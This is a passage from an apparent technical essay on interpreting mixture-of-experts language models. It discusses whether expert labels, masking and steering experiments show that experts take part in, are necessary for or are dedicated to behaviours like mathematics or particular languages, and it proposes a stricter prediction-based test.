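For comparison, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked random experts, which changed nothing. But the model runs at most 12 of 1,024 experts at a time in each layer, so a random expert would almost never have run anyway. Blocking a different expert that was running would be a fairer control. As for the two blocks that failed, Ternovtsii and Bilak report that the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. The experts' labels described what they would write if they ran, but didn't reliably indicate when they would run.

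The paper also compares the experts used for the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and reports that 86% of them differ. In the first round of routing, the word uses four experts in each phrase and only one is the same, so six of the seven distinct experts differ. The example shows that context can change a token's route, as the Qwen and gpt-oss studies also found. But it is a single pair of phrases, and it doesn't show which property of the context made the difference.

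Does the small space explain the choice? The score of expert $i$ can be rewritten as

$$\frac{c_i \cdot Ph}{\lVert Ph \rVert} = \frac{(P^{\top} c_i) \cdot h}{\lVert Ph \rVert}$$

if each $c_i$ has length one. The denominator is the same for every expert, so it doesn't affect their order. For any given token, the router picks exactly the experts that an ordinary linear router with rows $P^{\top} c_i$ would pick. The design has real advantages, because only 64 dimensions of the hidden state can matter and anyone can see which experts lie close together. But the question of why "bank" lands near one expert and not another now concerns $P$, which training produced just as it produces an ordinary router matrix. Nobody has put the 64 coordinates into words. The names in this space come from the experts' output directions, so they describe what lies at each point and not what brings a token there.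 Most of the gap has moved into the projection.

Control doesn't require a readable space either. Ternovtsii and Bilak ran prompts through a model with a linear router to find suitable experts, and could then steer it about as effectively as a model with a readable space.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's results transfer only in part to large models. An expert with one input direction, one activation and one output direction is in effect a single neuron, whereas an expert in Qwen3 or OLMoE contains hundreds. A label that works for one neuron is little evidence that a sentence can describe hundreds of them. Ternovtsii and Bilak decline to generalise to larger models or to experts of the usual kind. Their work is best read as showing that a router and its experts can be simple enough to edit precisely.

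### Taking part, being needed and doing nothing else

"B explains the behaviour" can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. B takes part in the behaviour if it runs and its output contributes to the result. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and dedicated to the behaviour if it does nothing else.

Most of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses often for mathematics are not individually necessary, but they may be necessary together. When Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of experts per token from eight to seven, the model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell only from 95.2% to 95.0%. With four experts it was 78.4%, and with two it was 19.6%.

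Much of the model's performance in Bengali depends on the early Bengali experts as a group, but Swahili depends on them too, so they are not dedicated to Bengali. The late French experts come closer to being dedicated, since masking them hardly affected other languages. But this test masked the experts as a group and measured only side effects on other languages, so it doesn't show whether a particular expert selects French words, handles French spelling or keeps the model from switching to English.

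The claim that an expert is dedicated to one behaviour is the hardest to support because it covers everything the expert does. Experimenters can only test a sample of other behaviours, and if that sample is narrow, almost any expert will look dedicated. The same limit applies to Monet's removal of knowledge by subject.

Whether expert B counts as necessary also depends on how it is removed. An engineer who wants to delete B needs to know what happens when C replaces it, because C will run in the finished model. Finding out what B contributed to a past answer also requires the result with B's output set to zero.

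### Control without explanation, and a test that would ask for more

Switching experts on or off can be useful even if nobody knows what the experts do. A company that needs a coding model to fit on fewer machines can prune half the experts, run its tests and use the result. Steering that raises a model's Swahili score by two points is useful in the same way. This is a fair defence of the methods as engineering, which is mostly how their developers present them.

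The defence covers only behaviour that someone has tested, whereas an explanation is useful because it predicts effects on inputs that nobody has tried. A developer who masks a group of experts labelled "Bengali" has no reason to check whether the model's Swahili has changed too. Hu and colleagues cite work that changes models' safety behaviour by switching experts on and off, where an unforeseen side effect could be harmful.

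That suggests a stronger test, in which researchers would use one collection of text to describe what B does and when the router selects it, then leave both descriptions unchanged. Using only these descriptions, they would predict which outputs on new text will change when they disable B, in what direction, and which will stay the same. They would then run the intervention twice, once with B's output set to zero and once with B masked, and repeat both versions with another expert of similar weight that runs on the same tokens.

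The choice of test cases matters a great deal. Suppose researchers disable expert B at one token at a time, and B runs on 125 of 1,000 tokens. Disabling B does nothing on the other 875, so correctly predicting "no effect" on those shows only that someone could tell when B runs. The hard cases are among the 125. If disabling B changes the model's next word on 20 of them, guessing "affected" whenever B runs has a precision of 0.16 and an F1 of 0.28. If someone instead uses a description of B to flag 25 tokens, including 15 of the 20 affected ones, the F1 is 0.67. That description would have to contain information about B's function that the routing record lacks.

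Parts of this test have already been done. Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences from their labels, but did not disable the experts. Chen, Cai and colleagues identified experts on reading passages and measured the effect of masking them on mathematics and translation, thereby testing the labels on new material. If someone had used those labels to predict that each late mask would disrupt only its own language, they would have been right for French, German and Bengali but largely wrong for Spanish, where consistency fell by only 5 points. A similar prediction for the early masks would have entirely missed the damage to Swahili.
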